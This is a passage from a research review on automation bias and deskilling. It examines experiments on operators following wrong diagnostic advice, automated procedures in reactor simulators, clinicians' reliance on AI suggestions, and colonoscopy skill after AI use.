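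When the aid was right, its users identified nearly 100% of the faults, compared with about 91% for the group without it. On the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, 18 of the 42 aided participants (43%) followed the wrong advice, while only 1 of the 14 unaided participants got the fault wrong. The three versions of the aid did not differ significantly, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a substantial difference.

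Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every value they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each value than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed a conflict. Those who missed it went through the values at their usual pace, and Manzey and colleagues suspected that they had looked at the evidence without taking it in.

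They tested this idea in a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the version that also carried out the repair. The aid ended each session with a wrong diagnosis, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. For half the participants, it had also made a mistake at the start of the session. The table shows how many people followed the final wrong diagnosis:

| Earlier experience of the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
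|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One mistake at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Participants who had seen the aid make an earlier mistake followed its final mistake much less often (2 of 44) than those who had not (9 of 44). A longer run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. This fits poorly with the idea that people check less as an aid keeps working, but the numbers are small, and a laboratory session of about two hours is a weak test of a habit that might form over years.

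After the early mistake, trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but participants did not check less as their trust returned. Among participants in the longer sessions, those who had seen the early mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary values when the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. A plant that surveyed its operators' trust would have missed this lasting difference in checking.

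As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the values had shown. Of the eleven people who had accepted it, six had not opened everything they needed. Four of the other five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one person knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid's advice anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

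Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Their evidence is good, because only 4 of the 77 participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble recalling the values. But the questions came after the decision, so someone who had accepted the diagnosis might have read the low flow correctly and then remembered it as normal because that fitted the diagnosis. The slower pace of successful participants in the first experiment supports the researchers' explanation, though four people are too few to confirm it.

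In the two experiments together, 16 of the 29 people who followed the wrong advice had opened every value they needed. A rule requiring operators to open the relevant instruments before accepting a diagnosis would not have stopped those 16, and a log of their clicks would have shown a complete check.

People followed wrong advice at widely varying rates, even with similar equipment. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants did so in one earlier study with the simulation and 75% in another. In the second study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of the 24 participants with an aid that sometimes missed faults. These participants later made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors, so experience of one kind of failure may not prepare people for another.

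Applying any of these percentages to a reactor crew would be unwise. The students worked alone, had a few hours of training and risked nothing by being wrong. A licensed crew has years of training and several people who can question a diagnosis. A crew may also have used an aid for years without it making a mistake, an experience no laboratory session can reproduce.

Professional training does not remove the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used aids that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not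 overcome it. Some licensed operators would therefore probably follow a wrong diagnosis, but we can't reliably estimate how many from these findings.

### Falsified instruments in a reactor simulator

A pilot study at Idaho National Laboratory came closer to real control-room conditions, although it tested false instrument readings and not a diagnostic aid. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, examined how operators would respond if an attacker made the displays look normal during an accident. Two licensed operators with 60 years of combined experience worked as one crew in a full-scope simulator for three days.

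The researchers simulated two accidents in which the reactor lost coolant. In one, two valves opened when they should have stayed shut, letting coolant into a system not built for such high pressure. In the other, modelled on Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. The crew faced each accident once with true readings and twice with some readings falsified to look normal. The researchers ran other malfunctions in between so that the crew would not learn what to expect.

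The core had enough cooling in every scenario, and the operators did not report a significantly higher workload when the readings were false. They noticed that some indicators looked wrong and joked once that it could be a cyber-attack. Adams (2019) adds in her slides on the pilot that the plant's automatic systems sometimes acted before the operators did, so the safe outcomes do not show that the operators recognized the false readings in time.

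One crew cannot show how others would perform. The operators had fewer colleagues than in a real control room and no field operator to inspect equipment. They always saw the true readings before the false ones, so growing familiarity with the simulator could have hidden any harm from the false ones. On the first day, they had trouble finding the right panels and tried to work out what was wrong with the plant. They then went back to following the procedures, keeping the plant safe and leaving diagnosis until it was stable, as they said they would do at work.

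That habit could protect a crew from a wrong diagnosis in an emergency, when they follow procedures based on symptoms. It offers less protection in the milder disturbances for which Cho and Lee designed their screen, because the crew must then choose among many procedures based on what they think is wrong. Cho and Lee warn that a late or wrong choice can turn a disturbance into an emergency.

Adams proposed misleading operators into choosing the wrong procedure in later studies. Researchers could do this by having a support system give a wrong diagnosis while the panels show the true readings. They could then measure how often licensed crews follow the advice even though their own instruments contradict it.

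## Automated procedures and controls in the reactor control room

Besides giving advice, some control-room software finds the readings a procedure calls for, checks whether a condition holds, or opens and closes valves itself. The operator then watches the work instead of doing it. An operator who only watches may lose track of the plant's condition, which matters most when the automation stops or makes an error and the operator has to take over.

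### From paper to automatic execution

Paper procedures are cumbersome in an emergency. Operators have to switch between them, especially when two accidents overlap, and look up each reading elsewhere because the page doesn't show the current state of the plant. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, has defined three levels of computerised procedure, which Qing, Liu and colleagues describe in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (2021). An electronic procedure shows the page on a screen. A computer-based procedure adds the live readings for each step. At the highest level, procedure-based automation, the operator authorises a series of steps and the computer carries them out.

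Take an invented step: "If the water level in steam generator 2 is below 30%, start the backup pump." The levels would divide the work as follows:

| Task | Paper | Electronic procedure | Computer-based procedure | Procedure-based automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the water level | Operator | Operator | Computer | Computer |
| Decide whether it is below 30% | Operator | Operator | Operator or computer | Computer |
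| Start the pump | Operator | Operator | Operator | Computer, once authorised |

Suppose an operator authorises ten steps and the computer stops at the seventh because a valve has not moved. The operator has to find out what the first six steps did, whether the plant responded, and whether it is still safe to continue. An operator who had done the steps by hand would already know most of this. A wrong sensor reading could cause more trouble, because the computer might complete all ten steps without giving the operator a reason to check them.

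### Twenty students and a ruptured tube

In many reactors, hot water from the core passes through thin tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water leaks into that supply and can reach the atmosphere. Qing and colleagues simulated this accident with 20 nuclear engineering students, none of whom had operated a plant's control systems. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each student handled the accident alone with each of three procedures (paper, electronic and computer-based), in random order.

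The researchers froze the screens once in each run to test situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the plant is doing now and what will happen next. They asked what the student had noticed, what it meant and what would follow. The table shows how average scores differed from those with paper. Differences in awareness are in percentage points of correct answers, and differences in performance are in points on the researchers' own scale.

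| Measure | Electronic procedure | Computer-based procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the state of the plant | −9.4 | −18.8 |
| Understanding it | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Predicting what comes next | −4.4 (not significant) | −18.1 |
| Overall awareness | −5.3 (not significant) | −16.5 |
| Performance | +6.6 | +21.9 |

Qing and colleagues suggest that students using the computer-based procedure looked mainly at the procedure screen and noticed less on the other three screens. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that people check raw data less when a machine handles the task.

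They also argue that the lower mental workload left students less able to analyse and predict. The evidence for this is weaker. Workload ratings fell as automation increased, but only one of the questionnaire's six parts, physical demand, differed significantly. The lower ratings may mainly reflect students having fewer pages to turn and screens to search.

The experiment doesn't show that reduced awareness did any harm. The computer-based procedure never failed, and students performed best with it. The researchers would have had to make the procedure fail, or introduce a fault it didn't cover, to find out whether students had become less able to cope without it. They also didn't test automatic execution, where taking over would probably be hardest. In a real crew, a colleague might notice what one operator misses.

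### A prediction about failures

The students' results match part of a broader prediction called the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. It concerns the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from sorting information to choosing and carrying out actions. Supporters of the prediction expect more automation to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but they also expect performance to suffer more when the automation fails, because operators have lost track of what is happening.

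*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014. The meta-analysis combined 18 studies and found, as predicted, that routine performance was better and workload was lower, but people performed worse after failures and had less situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 studies had used participants other than students. Only one of the four, Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots, found that routine performance improved with more automation, and none found a significant loss of situation awareness. But a non-significant result means little in a very small study, and one of the four had only six participants.

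### Licensed crews at Halden

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews ran test procedures on a plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close.

Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected changes in workload or in how well crews handled the stuck valve. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

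Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed rather than the automation. In a proper test, the procedure system would stop working, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical change in the plant. An aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

This objection limits what the experiment can show, but the experiment is still relevant. Crews need to notice plant faults while a computer runs a procedure, and the experiment tested whether automation made this harder. It did not test what crews would do if the computer told them to open the wrong valve.

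Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators also answered at the end of the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that automation helped crews follow events as they happened.

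The operators' ratings of how far they had lost touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The ratings changed clearly with the degree of automation (p below 0.01). The overall test for situation awareness was borderline (p = 0.05), although a separate test for a steady rise found a large effect. Feeling out of touch is a reason to look for problems that the other measures missed, though it does not prove that an operator would respond badly.

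Eight crews are also too few to rule out a moderate harm. In a comparison of two degrees of automation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average effect was larger than its typical variation from crew to crew. Crews may have learned to expect the fault, since every scenario involved a valve that stayed open. Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not test whether automation improved it.

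In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning answered some likely criticisms by pointing out that other Halden experiments with similar methods had found the expected effects, and that the awareness questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios. Those differences suggest that the questionnaire measures something real, but not necessarily knowledge of current plant conditions. They later argued that the burden of proof lies with those who make a prediction. That is a fair demand of designers who want to apply the lumberjack effect to control rooms, but it does not make a null result from eight crews evidence that automation is safe.

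The slides also describe a test at the French utility EDF, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers, and they worked alone and did not have to use the system. In a 2009 experiment at Halden, also described in the slides, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts examined 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the predicted decline in performance did not occur. However, the experiment did not compare different degrees of automation.

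### Students and operators with automatic controls

*Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), a report to the NRC, compares reactor startups by 20 students and 20 licensed operators in a simplified simulator. In some startups, participants moved the control rods by hand, and in others they set a target and the automation moved the rods. Either way, they had to keep the core temperature below a limit, or the reactor would shut down.

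Students were about four times as likely to make an error on tasks involving automation, although this result met only a lenient 90% confidence level. Many failed to watch the core temperature while the automation moved the rods. Licensed operators were about 1.7 times as likely to make an error with automation, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may overcome the problem.

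The study's list of errors gives little support for that suggestion. In the fully automatic startup, six of the 15 licensed operators caused an unintended shutdown, compared with three of the 15 students. Most of these operators raised the reactor's power too fast or noticed the rising temperature too late. They may have made similar errors with manual controls, which would explain why automation made no clear difference for them. The simulator was also unlike the operators' own plants, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often they would unintentionally shut down a real reactor.

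Studies of students doing laboratory tasks therefore give the lumberjack effect reasonable support, but it remains uncertain for licensed crews. An experiment could settle the matter by making the automation stop halfway or carry out a wrong step, then comparing crews who had been using different degrees of automation.

### Different kinds of automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the question of what counts as a failure. They argue that overly narrow or broad definitions limit what models of human performance can explain. They distinguish several mechanisms of failure. Automation can lose a function, for instance when its power fails. It can work as designed but receive bad data, or compensate for a fault elsewhere and so hide it. Sometimes operators cannot tell which mode it is in.

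Suppose a controller keeps the water level in a tank constant by adjusting a pump. The pump normally supplies 2 litres a second, to replace water that the plant uses, and can supply up to 10. The level could fall for three different reasons:

- **Lost function.** The controller loses power and the pump stops. The level starts to fall immediately, and an alarm soon sounds.
- **Hidden fault.** A small leak develops and slowly grows. The controller increases the flow to match, so the level stays constant until the leak exceeds 8 litres a second. Before then, the only sign of trouble is the rising pump flow.
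- **Misunderstood mode.** An operator has left the pump at a fixed flow of 2 litres a second, but a colleague thinks the controller is adjusting it. When a leak starts, the colleague sees the level fall and waits for a correction that never comes.

A loss-of-power alarm would help only with the lost function. The crew would need to watch the pump flow to catch the hidden leak early, and they would need a clear display of the controller's mode to avoid the misunderstanding. An experiment that only switches the controller off would not test how well crews detect the hidden leak, which is the failure most likely to cause an omission error.

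This classification also clarifies the dispute over the Halden experiment. Wickens and colleagues wanted the procedure system itself to fail, whereas a broader definition also includes cases where the automation works but does not deal with a fault in the plant. Researchers need to specify the failure mechanism before the experiment, or supporters of the lumberjack effect can dismiss an unwelcome result as the wrong kind of failure, and critics can count almost any fault as a test.

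It is not yet clear that operators respond differently to each mechanism, though researchers at Halden have begun to study failures involving several interacting systems. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that human-factors specialists should focus on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, since accidents can happen even when the automation works as designed. Chiou, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), thinks the classification may not directly help prevent failures but could help testers find hazards.

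### When the procedure does not fit

Even when the computer works properly, a procedure can fall short because its writers did not foresee the situation. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-examined recordings of five licensed crews at Halden. Each crew faced two accidents in which following the procedures was not enough to shut the plant down safely and effectively.

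In one scenario, a small leak began in one steam generator, and eight minutes later another generator developed a leak that grew into a complete tube rupture. The larger leak masked the smaller one because crews could explain radiation readings from the first generator as "shine", or radiation from the larger leak nearby. They had to isolate both generators to release as little radioactive material as possible.

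Only two of the five crews recognised that both generators were damaged. One kept both possibilities open and followed up its request for information about the first generator. The other did so only after a field operator called with the radiation results. Two more crews asked for samples but never followed up. In the remaining crew, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor suggested several times that they test the first generator, but the supervisor believed otherwise.

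In the other scenario, the plant was losing coolant through leaks that the crews could not isolate. Good performance included looking for the leaks, although the procedures did not require it. Two crews searched seriously, one made a limited attempt and two did not try. The crews that searched were not generally slower to complete the procedures. However, one of the two that searched seriously scored only 2.5 out of 5 because it handled other parts of the accident poorly.

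Andersen and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what a person already believes. They suggest that procedures can strengthen this bias because the procedures don't include steps for diagnosing the problem or looking for alternative information. In the first scenario, every crew tried to get samples early on, but all except one stopped trying after entering the emergency procedures.

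That timing fits their suggestion, but the study had no comparison group working without procedures. The crews were also working in an unfamiliar plant, and the growing emergency left them less time to follow up on samples. The re-analysis was exploratory, and the researchers looked for differences between crews after they knew how each had scored.

These accidents show that a crew relying completely on symptom-based procedures may miss a second fault. All the crews worked with the same degree of automation, so the recordings cannot show whether automatic execution would make this worse. Automatic execution might discourage crews from looking beyond the procedure, or it might give them more time to do so.

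### Errors that operators and colleagues catch

Another person in the control room may catch an operator's mistake. Park and colleagues examined how often this happens, using records of licensed crews training in South Korean simulators. They compared conventional control rooms with digital ones that have individual workstations, a large shared display and computerised procedures. The table shows how many errors the operator or a colleague corrected:

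| Type of error | Conventional control rooms | Digital control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 6 of 17 (35%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 1 |
| Planning and directing the response | 23 of 83 (28%) | 40 of 146 (27%) |
| Carrying out actions | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 77 (13%) |

Crews in digital control rooms corrected a much smaller share of their errors in carrying out actions than crews in conventional ones, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Park and colleagues suggest that arranging and navigating screens gives operators extra work. That could explain why operators might make more errors, but it doesn't explain as easily why they correct a smaller share of them. Another possible explanation is that operators find it harder to see what a colleague is doing at a separate workstation. The conventional and digital simulators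 also represented different types of plant, so the displays may not be the only cause.

The other differences are less certain. Crews in digital rooms corrected a larger share of errors in gathering information, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Crews made too few errors in interpreting the situation to compare the two kinds of room, although these errors are the most relevant to a wrong diagnosis.

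Park and colleagues also studied people working alone in a compact reactor simulator to estimate what other crew members contribute. Licensed operators corrected 3 of their 27 errors, and students corrected none of their 82. The operators corrected 1 of 12 errors in gathering information, compared with 15 of 27 for full crews in digital control rooms. The rates were much closer for errors in carrying out actions, at 1 of 9 for the lone operators and 10 of 77 for the crews.

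Colleagues may therefore be better at catching a misread instrument than a wrong action. But the lone operators used a different simulator and did different tasks, and each of their rates depends on a single corrected error. The records are also limited to people's own mistakes, and a crew might be less likely to challenge a step that the computer carried out, particularly if nobody saw it happen.

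## Experience, time pressure, accountability and loss of skill

To catch wrong advice from a computer, a person has to check it and know enough to recognise the mistake. Experience should help people recognise mistakes, while time pressure, tiredness and accountability should affect how carefully they check. Months of working with a computer aid could weaken both their checking and their ability to recognise mistakes. Nearly all the evidence on these factors comes from clinicians and students, not licensed reactor crews.

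### Pathologists and a countdown

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to make this estimate for 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI program's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The program was a real one and made substantial errors on about half of the images.

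Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring separately. They counted automation bias when a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common DNA test, and the participant moved to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. They used anchoring to mean the pull of the AI's number, though the term often means the pull of a person's own first impression. A participant who moves from 60% to 45% because of an AI estimate of 30% shows anchoring without automation bias, since all three numbers are above 25%.

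Participants changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. That figure understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 include images that the AI got right and images that the participant had already got wrong. If the participant had at first been right and the AI wrong in 120 of the estimates, for instance, participants would have switched to a wrong judgement in 32% of them. But some participants would have crossed the 25% line on a second look without any advice, and the experiment had no group that made both estimates unaided.

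Participants also corrected 29 wrong judgements after seeing a correct AI estimate. Switching to the AI's side of the line therefore made slightly more judgements wrong than right. The average error across all the images still fell, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An aid can make most estimates more accurate and still move some that are near a treatment threshold to the wrong side of it.

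Time pressure did not change how often participants gave up a correct judgement, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The overturned estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. But the errors varied widely, and with only 19 estimates in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

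There is better evidence that participants moved closer to the AI's number when they were in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues measured this with the formula:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Reliance was measured as how far participants moved from their initial estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A participant who ignored the AI scored 0, and one who adopted its estimate scored 1. Moving from 60% to 45% when the AI's estimate was 30% scored 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

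However, the formula ignores whether a participant moves towards or away from the AI's estimate. Someone who moves from 60% to 70% when the AI's estimate is 30% still scores 0.2. Ordinary inconsistency between two looks at an image therefore raises the score, and a countdown probably makes people less consistent. A statistical model that accounts for direction also estimated a greater weight on the AI's number under time pressure (0.48 instead of 0.41). Even this model could overstate the AI's influence, because the AI's estimate and a pathologist's second estimate both depend on how many tumour cells the image contains.

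Moving halfway towards advice can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. The countdown made the pathologists' unaided estimates worse, so they had good reason to rely on the AI when rushed. However, they did not rely on it selectively enough, because its inaccurate estimates still influenced theirs, though less than its accurate ones did. A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of a working day in which the pressure comes from a long list of cases.

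### Trainees and experienced clinicians

The more experienced pathologists gave the AI's number less weight. In Rosbach and colleagues' model, reliance was about 0.18 lower among people with more than 15 years of experience than among those with less than five, although only two participants were in the least experienced group. People who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt sure of their aided estimates relied on it more. In the second case, agreement with the AI may have made them feel sure.

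Less experienced radiologists also did worse when a simulated AI suggested the wrong mammogram category. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even sharper contrast in a very small study. They gave 21 clinicians the records of real children and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Eleven of the clinicians had completed their medical training. Everyone read four records, two of them with software that underlined behaviour relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. The table shows how many decisions were correct:

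| | No software | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 |
| Training completed | 15 of 22 (68%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues report that the effect of a wrong suggestion depended significantly on training (p = 0.031). But the 0% for trainees is based on only four decisions. If training made no difference to how people handled wrong suggestions, a split as uneven as 0 of 4 versus 4 of 6 would still occur in about 1 in 13 such experiments.

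Only two of the children's records came with a wrong suggestion. For one of them, the software suggested that the child did not have autism, but the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child did. Four of the six clinicians who saw the suggestion still made the wrong decision. Three of the six who read the record without the software also got it wrong, so the software may have had little to do with the errors.

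Experienced clinicians may also distrust good advice. They made the right decision less often with a correct suggestion than with no software, though that difference, too, could be due to chance. Leroy and colleagues think the clinicians' scepticism may sometimes be excessive. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants' confidence averaged 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right, and a trainee who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to ask a supervisor.

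Together with the larger mammography study, these results make it likely that experience offers some protection, probably because experts can compare the aid's answer with their own. However, Leroy and colleagues cite research on wound diagnosis in which training and experience reduced agreement with wrong AI advice but did not eliminate it.

### Sleep-deprived operators

In an experiment with the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, tired participants were less ready than rested ones to accept whatever the machine told them. Thirty-two engineering students each worked two sessions a week apart, one during the day and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. An aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the second session, when it got one wrong. Half the students encountered this error during the day and half at night.

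Seven of the 16 students followed the wrong diagnosis during the day, but only one of the 16 did at night. The students also checked correct diagnoses more thoroughly when they were tired. They opened 97% of the values they needed, compared with 92% during the day, and took about 23 seconds to order a repair, compared with 20.

During the day, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about 62% of the values they needed to check it, and those who rejected it had opened all of them. Incomplete checking therefore explains more of the errors here than in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, where most people who followed wrong advice had opened everything.

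The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and made an extra effort to avoid mistakes. At night, this effort left them slower to respond to a second task. When students whose aid also carried out repairs had to go back to diagnosing faults on their own, they had more trouble at night than during the day.

The students had time to check more carefully, whereas the pathologists had only ten seconds. Tiredness could therefore have a different effect in a busy control room. The students had also lost one night's sleep for a paid experiment, so they had good reason to notice how tired they were. An operator on a rotating shift may have stopped noticing. The experiment is only weak evidence that tired crews would catch more errors, though it is a good reason not to assume that fatigue increases over-reliance.

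### Accountability and colleagues

People may also check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In a later flight-task experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer omission and commission errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this finding does not show that a manager could produce the same effect by making pilots feel accountable.

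Experiments give little support to the idea that adding a second person protects against over-reliance. When Skitka and colleagues compared two-person student crews with students working alone, the pairs were just as likely to miss events that the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong directives. When a recommendation is wrong, two people who see it start from the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has checked it.

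This result seems to conflict with the South Korean training records, in which full crews corrected many of their own errors. But those were human errors, and a colleague can notice a misread instrument because he has read it himself. If both people take the reading from the same aid, neither has an independent value to compare. Licensed crews also have defined roles that the students lacked, such as the shift technical advisor. An advisor can help only if the supervisor acts on the advice, and in one of the crews that Andersen and colleagues studied, the supervisor did not.

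### Blame for overruling the machine

Legal liability is a different form of accountability, because a court judges the decision after the patient has come to harm. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in a hypothetical case where an AI system had flagged a 50-year-old patient's scan as abnormal but the radiologist had judged it normal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

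About 75% of jurors faulted the radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for the one who had read it twice. If the two groups of jurors were about the same size, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologist missed the same abnormality in both cases, so the difference comes from how jurors viewed reading the scan once rather than twice.

Jurors may have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had taken more care. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that jurors may see a radiologist who reads only once as passively deferring to the machine, but that doesn't fit this case well, because the radiologist had overruled the machine.

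The verdicts give radiologists a reason to agree with a flag even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist is 98% sure that a flagged spot is harmless. If she dismisses it, there is a 2% chance that she has missed something serious, in which case the AI's flag will be evidence against her. If she orders another scan, she faces almost no legal risk, but the patient goes through an unnecessary test and perhaps a biopsy. Since most flags are false when disease is rare, radiologists who agree with flags to protect themselves could send many healthy people for further tests.

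Reading the scan first without the AI weakens this incentive but does not remove it, since more than half of the jurors still faulted the radiologist. Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes may also help. In an earlier experiment, Bernstein and colleagues found that jurors judged a radiologist less harshly when they had this information. A juror who knows that most of an AI's flags are false can see why a radiologist might reasonably dismiss one.

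The study measured jurors' opinions, not radiologists' behaviour, so it does not show that radiologists agree with AI to protect themselves. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, the findings may not predict real verdicts, and nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses an abnormality.

In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Michael Bruno, a radiologist on the research team, describes the risk of liability as a potential barrier to investment in AI and to the quality of care. A hospital that wants clinicians to say when they disagree with its AI would therefore have to consider how it treats those who overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong. Nuclear plants could discourage disagreement even without lawsuits, for example by requiring operators to give written reasons for rejecting a computer diagnosis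 but not for accepting one.

### Colonoscopy after months with AI

The mistakes described so far happened while people had the aid. Regular use could also make people worse at doing the task without it. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of this loss of skill in medicine and found only one study, on colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the large bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI software marks suspected polyps on the live video. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

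Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

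Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

The comparison was observational, however, and other things changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. Busier doctors may also have spent less time inspecting the bowel, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on this. They acknowledge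 that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest before the change, which could partly be a return from unusually good months to normal ones.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt. A randomised trial had found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth, so one would expect the aided rate to be well above the original 28.4%, but it was only 25.3% (186 of 734). Either the doctors' own searching had deteriorated so much that the software could not make up for it, or something else had lowered detection throughout the second period. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, though their data cannot rule out the second. They argue that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse at detection.

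A newer Norwegian study, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

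| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change). Without that adjustment, the group appears to have kept more than half of its gain, largely because different doctors did most of the examinations. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, which gave more weight to doctors who had been better all along.

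The study does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline.

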